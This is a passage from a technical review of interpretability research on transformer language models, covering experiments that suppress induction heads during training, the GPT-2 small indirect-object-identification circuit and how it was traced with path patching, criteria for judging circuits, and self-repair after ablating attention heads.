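At step 5,000, the loss on held-out text was 2.67 for the ordinary model, 2.70 for the control and 3.76 for the HAPAX model. Removing a random third of the training signal raised the loss by only 0.03, so most of the HAPAX model's increase comes from which tokens its training ignores.

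If the whole gap of 1.09 falls on the 31.7% of tokens that complete repeated pairs, the HAPAX model's loss on those tokens is about 3.4 higher than the ordinary model's, so it gives them roughly one-thirtieth of the probability. Copying evidently helps with a large share of ordinary text.

But the gap overstates what copying contributes, because the HAPAX model never trained on these tokens. For example, once "of the" has appeared in a passage, the training loss excludes "the" after every later "of". An ordinary model could predict many of these tokens from general knowledge of English, without copying. The HAPAX model learns that, among the tokens that count towards the loss, "the" no longer follows "of" in that passage. Part of its higher loss therefore comes from a learned tendency to avoid likely words. The control model still trained on most repeated pairs, so comparing the two models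 can't separate this effect from the effect of reduced copying.

The token-loss difference has a similar problem. It rose suddenly in the ordinary model, as in Olsson and colleagues' models, but got worse during training in the HAPAX model. Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. The sudden rise disappeared, and the ordinary and HAPAX models no longer differed significantly. The rise that Olsson and colleagues treated as the start of in-context learning therefore seems to have come mostly from models learning to copy.

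### Could a little induction have been enough?

HAPAX weakened induction without eliminating it, and what remained may have been enough for other abilities to develop. A stricter version also treated tokens with similar starting vectors as the same, such as "National" with and without a leading space. It ignored 52.5% of the tokens and left accuracy on repeated random tokens 89% below the ordinary model's.

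Few-shot accuracy was also lower, at 10.9% in the standard version and 12.8% with the answer kept out of the examples. This would fit with few-shot learning depending on induction, but it could also result from ignoring more than half of the tokens, many of which had little to do with copying. The researchers did not train a control model with the same share of tokens ignored at random. The stricter model translated better than the ordinary one (7.9% against 4.3%) and named capitals about as well (29.1% against 29.6%), so these abilities, at least, seem to need very little induction.

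The main results come from a single seed, but the other evidence is consistent with them. In the two extra pairs of runs, which used different hardware and numerical precision, the ordinary models had eight and nine heads with prefix-matching scores above 80%, while the HAPAX models had one and two. At 2.8 billion weights, the HAPAX model averaged 25.2% on the standard tasks and the ordinary model averaged 23.0%.

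A more serious limitation is that none of these models is very capable. For example, both 1-billion-weight models scored around 2% on translation from Polish, so comparing them provides little evidence about how a model learns to translate Polish. Training also stopped soon after the point where Yin and Steinhardt first saw function-vector heads in the Pythia models, and those heads kept getting stronger until the end of Pythia's much longer training run. Induction could still matter for abilities that develop later or only in larger models.

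HAPAX is therefore strong evidence that basic few-shot learning can develop without many induction heads forming suddenly, but weaker evidence that models could learn the same tasks with no induction at all.

### What makes induction heads form

The success of the HAPAX mask fits with research on which properties of text lead models to develop induction heads. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) distinguishes the frequency of repetition, which is how often a token recurs in a text, from its reliability, which is how often the recurring token is followed by the same token as before.

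They trained 60 small models on artificial text that had the word-pair statistics of real text but varied in these two properties. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 if reliability was at least 0.3, but did not form at a reliability of 0.1 even when frequency was 0.9. Text with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1 has just as many repeated pairs as text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but only the second produced induction heads. Reliability, which is how often copying gives the right answer, therefore matters most. HAPAX reduces it to zero on the tokens that count towards the loss.

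Repetition alone was not enough, however. Aoyama and colleagues also generated text in which each token was independent of the one before, apart from the repetition. Heads did not develop the prefix-matching pattern even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9.

They also found a formula for when induction heads start to appear in ordinary training:

```
number of updates = e^13.26 / (batch size^0.37 × context length^0.62)
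```

Batch size is the number of sequences in each weight update. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, and doubling the context length reduces this by about 35%. The formula fitted models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference, so the timing seems to depend on how much text a model sees per update.

Longer contexts can also slow the formation of induction heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified two-layer transformer that has to find the label of one item in a list. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. The results are compatible because a longer list in this task only adds wrong items to search through, while a longer passage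 of real text also contains more useful repetition.

Muşat and colleagues also showed that 19 numbers describe everything their model can learn, and that an induction head needs only three of them. When they let training change only those three, the head formed slightly sooner, so at least in this simple setting, an induction head can form without other structures developing first.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used the training data to control induction heads in a two-layer model with 3 million weights. They estimated how changing the weight of each token in the loss would affect each head, and found a group of tokens closely linked to the induction circuit. Most of these tokens completed repeated pairs. They then trained four models at each of four settings, multiplying the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads, while weights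 of 2 and 4 made them form sooner. Models trained with the normal weight of 1 usually had one induction head, and models with a weight of 4 often had three.

Wang and Murfet arrived at nearly the same intervention as HAPAX by a different method, which makes it more likely that the reward for copying produces these heads. Their experiment aimed to control the circuit and did not test few-shot learning.

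### Giving models more induction

If induction helps models develop few-shot learning, encouraging it early in training might improve few-shot accuracy. Sabry and Belz's experiment tests this, because the repeated snippets they mixed into the training text were most frequent early on. In models with 130 million and 500 million weights, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers but did not consistently improve few-shot accuracy.

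At 1 billion weights, the model trained only on natural text did better on simple few-shot tasks than the models trained with snippets. This doesn't clearly show that extra induction fails to help, because the natural-text model also had more heads with some tendency to copy (12, compared with six in the best model trained with snippets). The snippets also replaced natural text in training and made the models slightly worse at predicting it.

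In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) gave models an induction circuit before training began. They took a 127-million-weight model already trained on English and replaced its vocabulary and token vectors, so that only its internal layers carried over. When it trained on English again, it learned much faster than a model with random weights. Copying only the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a random model recovered 79% of this advantage after 30 million words. Using six random heads in place of the circuit's heads recovered 37%.

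They then built an induction circuit by hand, without copying any trained weights. It gave the full advantage, lowering the loss by about 0.23 compared with a random start. This is unusually direct evidence that an induction circuit improves prediction, because the hand-built version contained no knowledge of English that could explain the result.

In longer runs, most of the advantage disappeared between 15 and 30 million words of training, as the ordinary models formed their own induction heads. Having the circuit early therefore brought little lasting benefit for prediction. These runs were far too short to show an effect on function-vector heads, which appeared in the Pythia models only after more than 30 billion tokens.

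### When a later strategy reuses the same heads

An attention head can persist after the model stops using the strategy that the head first supported. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model on their earlier labelling task, but kept each handwritten character's label the same throughout training. The model could therefore either read the label from the sequence or memorise it.

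The model first used induction. After much more training, it switched to a mixed strategy, in which it memorised each character's label but still had to find that label in the sequence. The researchers detected the switch by swapping the two labels in a sequence. Early in training, the model gave the label shown next to the character, and later it gave the memorised one.

The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch. When Singh and colleagues put these heads' final weights into earlier checkpoints, the model behaved much as before, except at the very start of training. The first-layer heads changed from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The second-layer heads still copied labels, but they no longer worked as induction heads because the model now chose the label from memory.

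This resembles the way some induction heads turn into function-vector heads, but here the earlier strategy relied on the later one. Induction could form quickly only because the mixed strategy that eventually replaced it was already developing slowly and needed the same second-layer heads. The order in which two abilities appear is therefore a poor guide to which one needs the other.

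## The indirect-object-identification circuit and its first tests

Induction heads can help a model without copying anything. In GPT-2 small, four of them help the model choose between two names, as part of the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found. They identified the circuit by starting from a behaviour, completing IOI sentences, and looking for the heads that produce it, whereas most researchers who study induction heads start from a kind of head and investigate its uses.

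The prompts came from 15 templates filled in with random names, places and objects. Every prompt mentions two people and then names one of them again as the giver, so the right answer is the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the repeated one, and it ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

A logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. But the model gave the right name an average probability of 49%, so about half the probability went to words other than the two names. The logit difference doesn't measure that half, so the circuit describes how the model selects between Mary and John, not how it predicts a name rather than some other word.

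### One sentence through the circuit

A simple procedure solves the task: list the names, discard any that occur twice and output the one that remains. According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit does roughly this. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it works as follows:

1. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal about where it is.
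2. Also at the second "John", four induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John". They can find it because two previous-token heads have recorded at "went" that "John" came just before. The induction heads write the same kind of position signal.
3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pick up this signal. They use it to change the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to the first "John".
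4. Three name-mover heads, also at "to", attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The other ten heads are two negative name movers, which lower the scores of names, and eight backup name movers, which copy names mainly when the usual name movers are missing.

If the induction heads behaved as usual, they would promote "went" after the second "John", which doesn't help identify who gets the drink. On repeated random text, the two clearest induction heads in the circuit do match prefixes and copy. The same heads therefore contribute to two different behaviours, depending on what later heads read from them. The prefix-matching score doesn't distinguish these behaviours, and a fall in IOI performance after ablating the heads would not be evidence that the model solves the task by copying.

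### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits. Ordinary ablation is poorly suited to this kind of tracing because a head can affect the output both directly and through later heads. Suppose, for example, that head A adds 1 to the logit difference directly and also causes head B to add 2. Ablating A lowers the logit difference by 3, but that total doesn't separate the direct effect from the effect through B.

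Path patching measures one route at a time. To find how much A matters through B's query, a researcher would:

1. Run the IOI prompt and a reference prompt with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with A's output taken from the reference prompt. Hold every other head's output at its original value, and record the query that B would now compute.
3. Run the IOI prompt once more, replacing only B's query with the recorded one. Let everything after B respond, and measure the change in the logit difference.

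In the example, the score falls by 2. Doing the same for A's direct route to the output lowers it by 1. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) formally defines the method and shows that it matches the path-specific effect, Judea Pearl's measure of how much of a cause's influence travels along chosen routes.

Wang and colleagues first measured every head's direct effect on the logits. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 pushed the logits strongly towards the right name, and gave that name 59% of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

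They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Two more rounds led from the S-inhibition heads to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and from the induction heads to the previous-token heads.

This is better evidence than a list of heads whose removal lowers the score. The kind of entanglement that worries Saphra could explain a lower score, but not why the effect of removing a head passes through one particular input of the name movers.

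### Reversing the answer

Another experiment is even harder to explain as mere damage. To test whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the repeated name itself or its position, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. For example, swapping "Mary" and "John" in the first clause reverses the position signal but leaves John as the repeated name. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

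| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed (Mary repeated instead of John) | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The position and name signals from the S-inhibition heads both affect the model's answer, but position has more than twice the effect of the name. With both reversed, the model favored the wrong name almost as strongly as it normally favors the right one. Damaging the network might remove its preference, but there is no obvious reason it would create a strong preference for the exact name the altered signals indicate. So the model uses the S-inhibition heads on these prompts, regardless of how they developed.

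The position signal comes mainly from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing those heads' outputs with ones that carried an altered position reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads did. Changing which name occurred twice, but not where, had less than 8% of that effect.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the signal encoded the distance between the two occurrences of the name. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into simpler features. They found three features from an induction layer that were important for the task, and all three instead seemed to respond to repeated names according to whether the earlier occurrence came before or after "and".

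They checked this without the autoencoder by replacing the outputs of the two attention layers that contain the induction heads. The replacement outputs came from prompts with new names and with extra text at the start and between the two occurrences. This preserved 93% of the logit difference that the two layers' outputs account for. Outputs from prompts that differed only by using "alongside" instead of "and" preserved 43%.

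The rule "discard any name that occurs twice" may be less general than it sounds, because much of the signal depends on a word that joins the two names in every template. The model may well use other cues in sentences that introduce people differently.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, found some of the circuit's connections in the weights of GPT-2 small. They split each weight matrix into components that each read one kind of information and write another. The strongest inputs to an S-inhibition head included a duplicate-token head's component for repeated names and an induction head's component for induction. Deleting two components from that S-inhibition head's weights suppressed much of its usual attention to the repeated name. Because the published circuit guided the analysis, the results support the known connections but are less useful for finding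 missing ones.

### The missing MLPs

The circuit consists only of attention heads. Wang and colleagues concentrated on them because only attention moves information between positions, and they left all 12 MLPs running whenever they tested the circuit. Path patching also lets MLPs recompute their outputs in response to a patched head, so a head's "direct" effect on the output can include effects that pass through MLPs.

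In a separate experiment, mean-ablating the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any other MLP alone had little effect, but ablating the other 11 together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The task therefore requires some of the later MLPs, but no particular one of them. Removing 11 MLPs would probably damage most of the model's abilities, so the result doesn't show whether they do anything specific to names. The 26 heads can't perform the task alone, and claims about what "the circuit" achieves are about the heads together with all the MLPs.

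### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed that a circuit should be faithful, complete and minimal. Let M be the model, C the circuit, K a set of heads from the circuit, and v a single head. For any set of heads S, let F(S) be the average logit difference after mean-ablating every head outside S.

```
faithfulness gap     = |F(M) − F(C)|
incompleteness score = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|
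minimality score     = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|
```

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the full model. The model's logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. This figure depends on the ablation method.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to perform similarly no matter which heads are removed from both. Suppose either of two routes can produce a score of 4, and a researcher has found only one. That route alone is perfectly faithful. But removing it leaves the circuit with a score of 0 and the model with a score of 4, so the incompleteness score is 4.

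The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads gave low incompleteness scores. Wang and colleagues then used a greedy search, which builds a set by repeatedly adding whichever of a few candidate heads most increases the difference in performance between the circuit and the model. The search found sets with scores as high as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, such as two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and the researchers could not explain them.

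The search is designed to find the worst cases, so 3.09 isn't typical. But the criterion applies to every subset, so the circuit fails it. The model must handle some kinds of damage in ways the circuit doesn't capture. This is evidence against the circuit as a full account of how the model does the task, but not against the claim that the model uses the circuit's heads.

**Minimality** requires that removing any head in the circuit changes performance once some suitable set of other heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, with scores from about 1% to 37% of the model's logit difference. The weakest were two backup name movers. Removing either one, after many other heads were already gone, changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41.

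This test is lenient because the researchers could choose a different set K for each head, and because it counts changes in either direction. Once the other two name movers were removed, removing the third raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11. A head can therefore pass without helping the model get the right answer or mattering much in the intact model.

Removing whole classes of heads is more informative. The isolated circuit's logit difference started at 2.62, lower than the 3.10 that the faithfulness result implies. It fell to 0.24 without the S-inhibition heads, 0.60 without the duplicate-token heads, 0.97 without the induction heads and 1.31 without the previous-token heads. The duplicate-token and induction heads send similar signals, but neither class can fully replace the other in the isolated circuit.

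### Why a simpler circuit scored better

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and the weaker duplicate-token and induction heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But it was clearly less complete, because its performance fell much further than the model's when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads from both.

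The likely reason is that faithfulness compares only total scores, in which omissions can cancel out. Suppose three heads contribute 4, 1 and −1, for a total of 4. The first head alone matches the model exactly. Adding the third makes the circuit more complete but lowers its score to 3, so it seems less faithful. Something similar probably happens here. Removing both negative name movers from the full circuit raised its score from 2.62 to 4.07, above the intact model's, while leaving out heads that support the right name lowers it again.

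Researchers still use the three criteria, and circuits can still outperform the models they come from. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that, on one kind of few-shot prompt, 189 heads alone favoured the right label by 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the intact model. A circuit that outperforms the model hasn't reproduced the model's behaviour, even if it contains the heads that contribute most to it.

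Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how well faithfulness ranks circuits of equal size. They made variants of the IOI circuit by swapping some of its connections for others. They then measured each variant's faithfulness, meaning how closely its output probabilities matched the model's, and how often it gave the model's answer on new prompts. When they measured faithfulness with mean ablation, the variant with the better score gave the model's answer less often in 24.7% of pairs, compared with 6.1% when they used resampling. They measured answer agreement only with resampling, so some of the disagreement under mean ablation may come from using two kinds of ablation.

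An average can also hide cases where a circuit fails to match the model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that the 26-head circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The model was wrong on fewer than 1% of prompts, so the mismatches on those prompts hardly affect the average.

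With the outputs of other heads restored at selected positions, the circuit reproduced 75% of the errors on a separate set of prompts. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the restored heads' information about the object with information about a snack, 107 of 137 newly reproduced errors disappeared. The model's choice of name therefore depends slightly on the object John is giving away, which the three-step procedure ignores.

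### Predicting a mistake

If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two clauses of a prompt in which John is the giver. For comparison, they inserted a sentence about John into the same templates.

| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
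|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the wrong name (John) | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the right name (Mary) | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The predicted direction was correct. The control rules out the possibility that any extra sentence confuses the model. But it isn't neutral, because a third "John" should make the task easier if the model rejects repeated names. A sentence that mentioned neither person would have isolated the effect of the extra "Mary".

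This test complements the ablations because the model runs unmodified and produces every activation itself, which avoids the damage that ablation can do to a network. But it provides little evidence about which heads are responsible, because any mechanism that favours the less frequent name would make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing about the circuit. The test supports their account of the procedure, and the patching experiments support their account of where in the model it happens.

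The procedure only approximates what the model does, however. A model that followed it exactly would discard both names when both occur twice, and so would do no better than guessing. On such prompts, the real model still preferred the right name more than three-quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads then attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but they didn't work out how the model usually still prefers the right name.

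*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) compared the full model with the isolated circuit on the original prompts and on versions with one or two extra mentions of "Mary". The model's logit difference fell from 3.48 on the original prompts to 2.12 with one extra mention and 1.23 with two. The circuit's logit differences were 3.12, 2.72 and 3.17, so it outperformed the model on both altered versions, where it should have failed.

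Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers isolate a circuit. Mean ablation cuts the duplicate-token heads off from every name except the second "John", so they can signal only John's repetition, which in effect gives the circuit the answer. Without the ablation, one of the model's S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". The isolated circuit's success on these prompts is therefore not evidence about how the intact model solves them.

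### Beyond sentences about Mary and John

The evidence that the model uses these heads on the original prompts is strong, especially for the S-inhibition heads, whose signal can reverse the answer. But none of these experiments measured the model's loss on ordinary text, where IOI sentences are probably too rare for the circuit's effect on them to change the loss noticeably. The experiments also don't show whether GPT-2 small had to develop this circuit to learn the task.

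The individual heads probably matter in other tasks too. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that part of the corresponding circuit in GPT-2 medium performs a more general procedure, copying one item from a list of options. *Talking Heads* (2024) likewise describes a combination of inhibition heads and mover heads that appears in several tasks.

Kissane and colleagues inspected the main features of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs. One of the IOI circuit's backup name movers, for example, also helps copy digits and complete web addresses. If ablating such a head raised the loss on ordinary text, the increase could come from any of these jobs, so it wouldn't measure how much the model gains from identifying indirect objects.

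## Why removing a head can leave behaviour intact

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three of the IOI circuit's name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Repeating the path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads now made the right name score higher than the other name. The eight strongest with no other role in the circuit are called its backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. The two negative name movers also changed. One lowered the right name's score less than usual, and the other raised it.

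In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a somewhat larger loss. Removing the name movers cut the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or about 11%, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

### Measuring self-repair

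Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it using a head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the right token's logit if nothing later in the model responds:

```
self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect
```

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit. Ablating the head removes that 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

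Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models, using a million tokens of ordinary text for the smaller ones. Self-repair was common when they ablated heads in later layers, but it was usually partial and varied a lot from token to token. For the same head, later parts of the model could restore almost none of the direct effect on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case the ablation raised the correct token's logit. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect was hardly related to the damage from ablation. Rushing and Nanda doubt that a single mechanism can explain all this.

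They also remark, without a systematic test, that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have this kind of backup. Their formula isn't well suited to testing this because it covers only what a head adds directly to the output, and a previous-token head affects the output mostly through later heads.

### Repair without a replacement

Self-repair occurred even for heads with no later heads or MLPs to compensate for them. The cause was normalisation. Before computing the logits, a model divides its final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so S falls to a new value S′ and everything else in the vector counts for more:

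```
change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit
                + (S/S′) × change in direct effect
```

Suppose a token has a logit of 10, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so removing the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on the 2% of tokens where that effect is largest. The figure is rough because they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

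Self-repair also comes from neurons that partly erase what earlier components add. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, together they add 0.3. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7. In Llama-7B, the neuron with the largest repair effect offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. Rushing and Nanda do not report how much of the total self-repair comes from such neurons. The neurons that erase vary from prompt to prompt, and many others change slightly in both directions.

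Erasure matters for the question of whether a head is in use. *The Hydra Effect* contrasts it with true backup in a toy model, which looks like this with numbers filled in:

| | Early part | Later part | Total | Later part once the early part is gone | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Removing the early part doesn't reduce the total in either case, and the formula gives a self-repair of 4 for both. But in the intact model, the early part adds nothing to the total under erasure and supplies all of it under backup.

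### Copy suppression

The negative name movers are closer to the erasure case. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the stronger one, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", GPT-2 small's earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

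To measure how much of the head's work this describes, they removed everything else it does. They restricted it to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next, and kept only its lowering of those tokens' logits. The restricted head still reproduced 76.9% of the original's direct effect on the model's predictions. The original head also lowers the model's loss on ordinary text, so its effect against the right answer on IOI prompts may well be a side effect of behaviour that is useful elsewhere.

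On an IOI prompt, the name movers promote "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so head 10.7 suppresses it. When the name movers are removed, head 10.7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads. When the name movers copy a name, their output also makes the backup heads attend less to names. Without that output, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it.

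The proportions are similar in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed the ten heads that contributed most directly to the right name and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 logits, other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalisation for the rest.

### Do backup heads wait for damage?

Despite their name, the backup heads are already active in the intact model. Gong and colleagues' figures put their contribution there at 0.57, and it grew step by step as the researchers removed more name movers.

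Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair isn't a reaction to damage at all. They took pairs of IOI prompts with the two names exchanged and moved the outputs of two name movers gradually from their values on one prompt towards their values on the other. They then measured how much each later head contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

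```
contribution = own + γ × λ
```

Here λ is 1 in the intact model and −1 when the name movers' signal is fully reversed. At the midpoint, λ is 0 and the signal no longer distinguishes the two names. The term "own" is the head's contribution at the midpoint. If γ is negative, the head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens.

Seven of the ten later heads tested fitted this pattern, all with a negative γ. For head 10.7 it was −0.89, so removing the name movers' signal raised that head's contribution by about 0.89. The next largest in magnitude was −0.13. The heads showed no sign of a threshold at which they switched on. A gentle curve might fit as well as a line, and ten heads in one model are a small sample, but the result suggests that ablation exposes a dependence that is always present.

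It also helps explain why self-repair is so noisy. A mean ablation puts λ near 0 on average, but for one name mover λ fell outside the range −1 to 1 in 40% of prompt pairs. The same ablation can therefore be a much larger change on one prompt than on another.

Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads sometimes move names on more general text, even without any ablation. These heads also start moving names on IOI prompts if they receive the input that the name movers normally get. This fits a view the researchers call iterative inference, in which successive layers adjust the model's prediction to improve it, and a head acts if earlier heads have left room for improvement. They offer this view tentatively because it fits poorly with circuits whose heads depend on one another in sequence.

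### Whole layers and the dropout guess

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect*, from Google DeepMind, tested a model with 7 billion weights that was trained without dropout. The researchers ablated whole attention layers, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

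After an ablation, later attention layers often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the top token's score lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. In some of the later layers, most of the repair came from the MLPs, so a large part of it was weaker suppression rather than one layer taking over from another.

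Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair. Evidence from Llama-7B also supports this. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in that model, and *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that the LLaMA developers do not report using dropout.

But dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, though these models also differ from GPT-2 in other ways. A fairer test would compare models that differ only in dropout. *Drop Dropout* trained and released Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights at dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, so researchers could measure self-repair in each.

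Further training can also increase self-repair. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair for one name mover grew as the model trained on more IOI sentences. The paper suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads might be the cause, but does not test this.

It is unclear why a model trained without dropout, which deliberately switches parts off, would learn to cope with missing ones. *The Hydra Effect* conjectures that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would have much the same effect as dropout. Wang and colleagues point out that training is unlikely to favour two perfectly redundant parts, but parts with different jobs may overlap on a narrow task. The second idea seems more plausible for the backup name movers, given what they do on other text. Their ability to replace missing heads on IOI prompts could then be a by-product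 of training, even though the backup heads themselves are not.

### Less repair in larger models

GPT-2 small may be an extreme case. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models on IOI prompts, removing from each a set of heads that together contributed 0.5 to the logit difference. In the 410-million-parameter model, repair was about 0.55, so the model did slightly better without those heads. In the 12-billion-parameter model, repair was only about 0.12, leaving a loss of 0.38.

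Part of the reason is that the larger model suppresses the right name less to begin with. Copy suppression lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so removing a head could lift much less suppression. Other heads also compensated less in the larger model. On this task, ablation therefore gives a better idea of what a head contributes in a large model than in a small one. This may not hold for other tasks, since the 7-billion-parameter model in *The Hydra Effect* recovered well from the loss of whole layers.

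### A cause with a backup is still a cause

In a standard example from the philosophy of causation, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle. If she hadn't thrown, Billy would have broken it with another rock. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because Suzy's throw forestalls Billy's. It is a problem for the simple view that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, because Suzy's throw broke the bottle even though it would have broken anyway.

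In overdetermination, unlike pre-emption, both rocks hit the bottle at once and either would have been enough to break it. The additive induction heads in Singh and colleagues' model are closer to overdetermination, because they all contribute in the intact model. The backup name movers fall between the two, because they contribute a little in the intact model and much more when the name movers are removed.

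*The Hydra Effect* suggests that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality may help decide which component is responsible in such cases. Roughly, the theory lets us hold some facts as they were and ask what difference the cause makes. For example, if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw his rock, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws hers.

In a language model, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the eight known backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by about 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backup heads were free to respond, a further drop of 0.57. The further drop was 0.90 when they instead fixed eight heads chosen by their own method, which looks for heads whose ablation matters more once the name movers are gone. It averaged 0.27 for eight random heads, but varied so much that the comparison with the known backups is not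 decisive.

The measured effect of removing a head depends on which later components are held fixed. Holding all of them fixed gives the head's direct effect, which is large even when a later neuron erases most of what the head adds. It makes more sense to prevent the backup heads from compensating but let the suppressing heads respond, because this suppression is part of the name movers' effect in the intact model.

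On IOI prompts, then, the model uses the name movers, but they are replaceable. The 5% figure is good evidence that the model can do the task without them, but poor evidence about what it does when they are intact.

### If removal costs nothing, what does the head explain?

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that if GPT-2 small does almost as well without the name movers, describing these three heads doesn't explain why it is good at the task. Rushing and Nanda similarly ask whether a head with a large direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but "compensated for".

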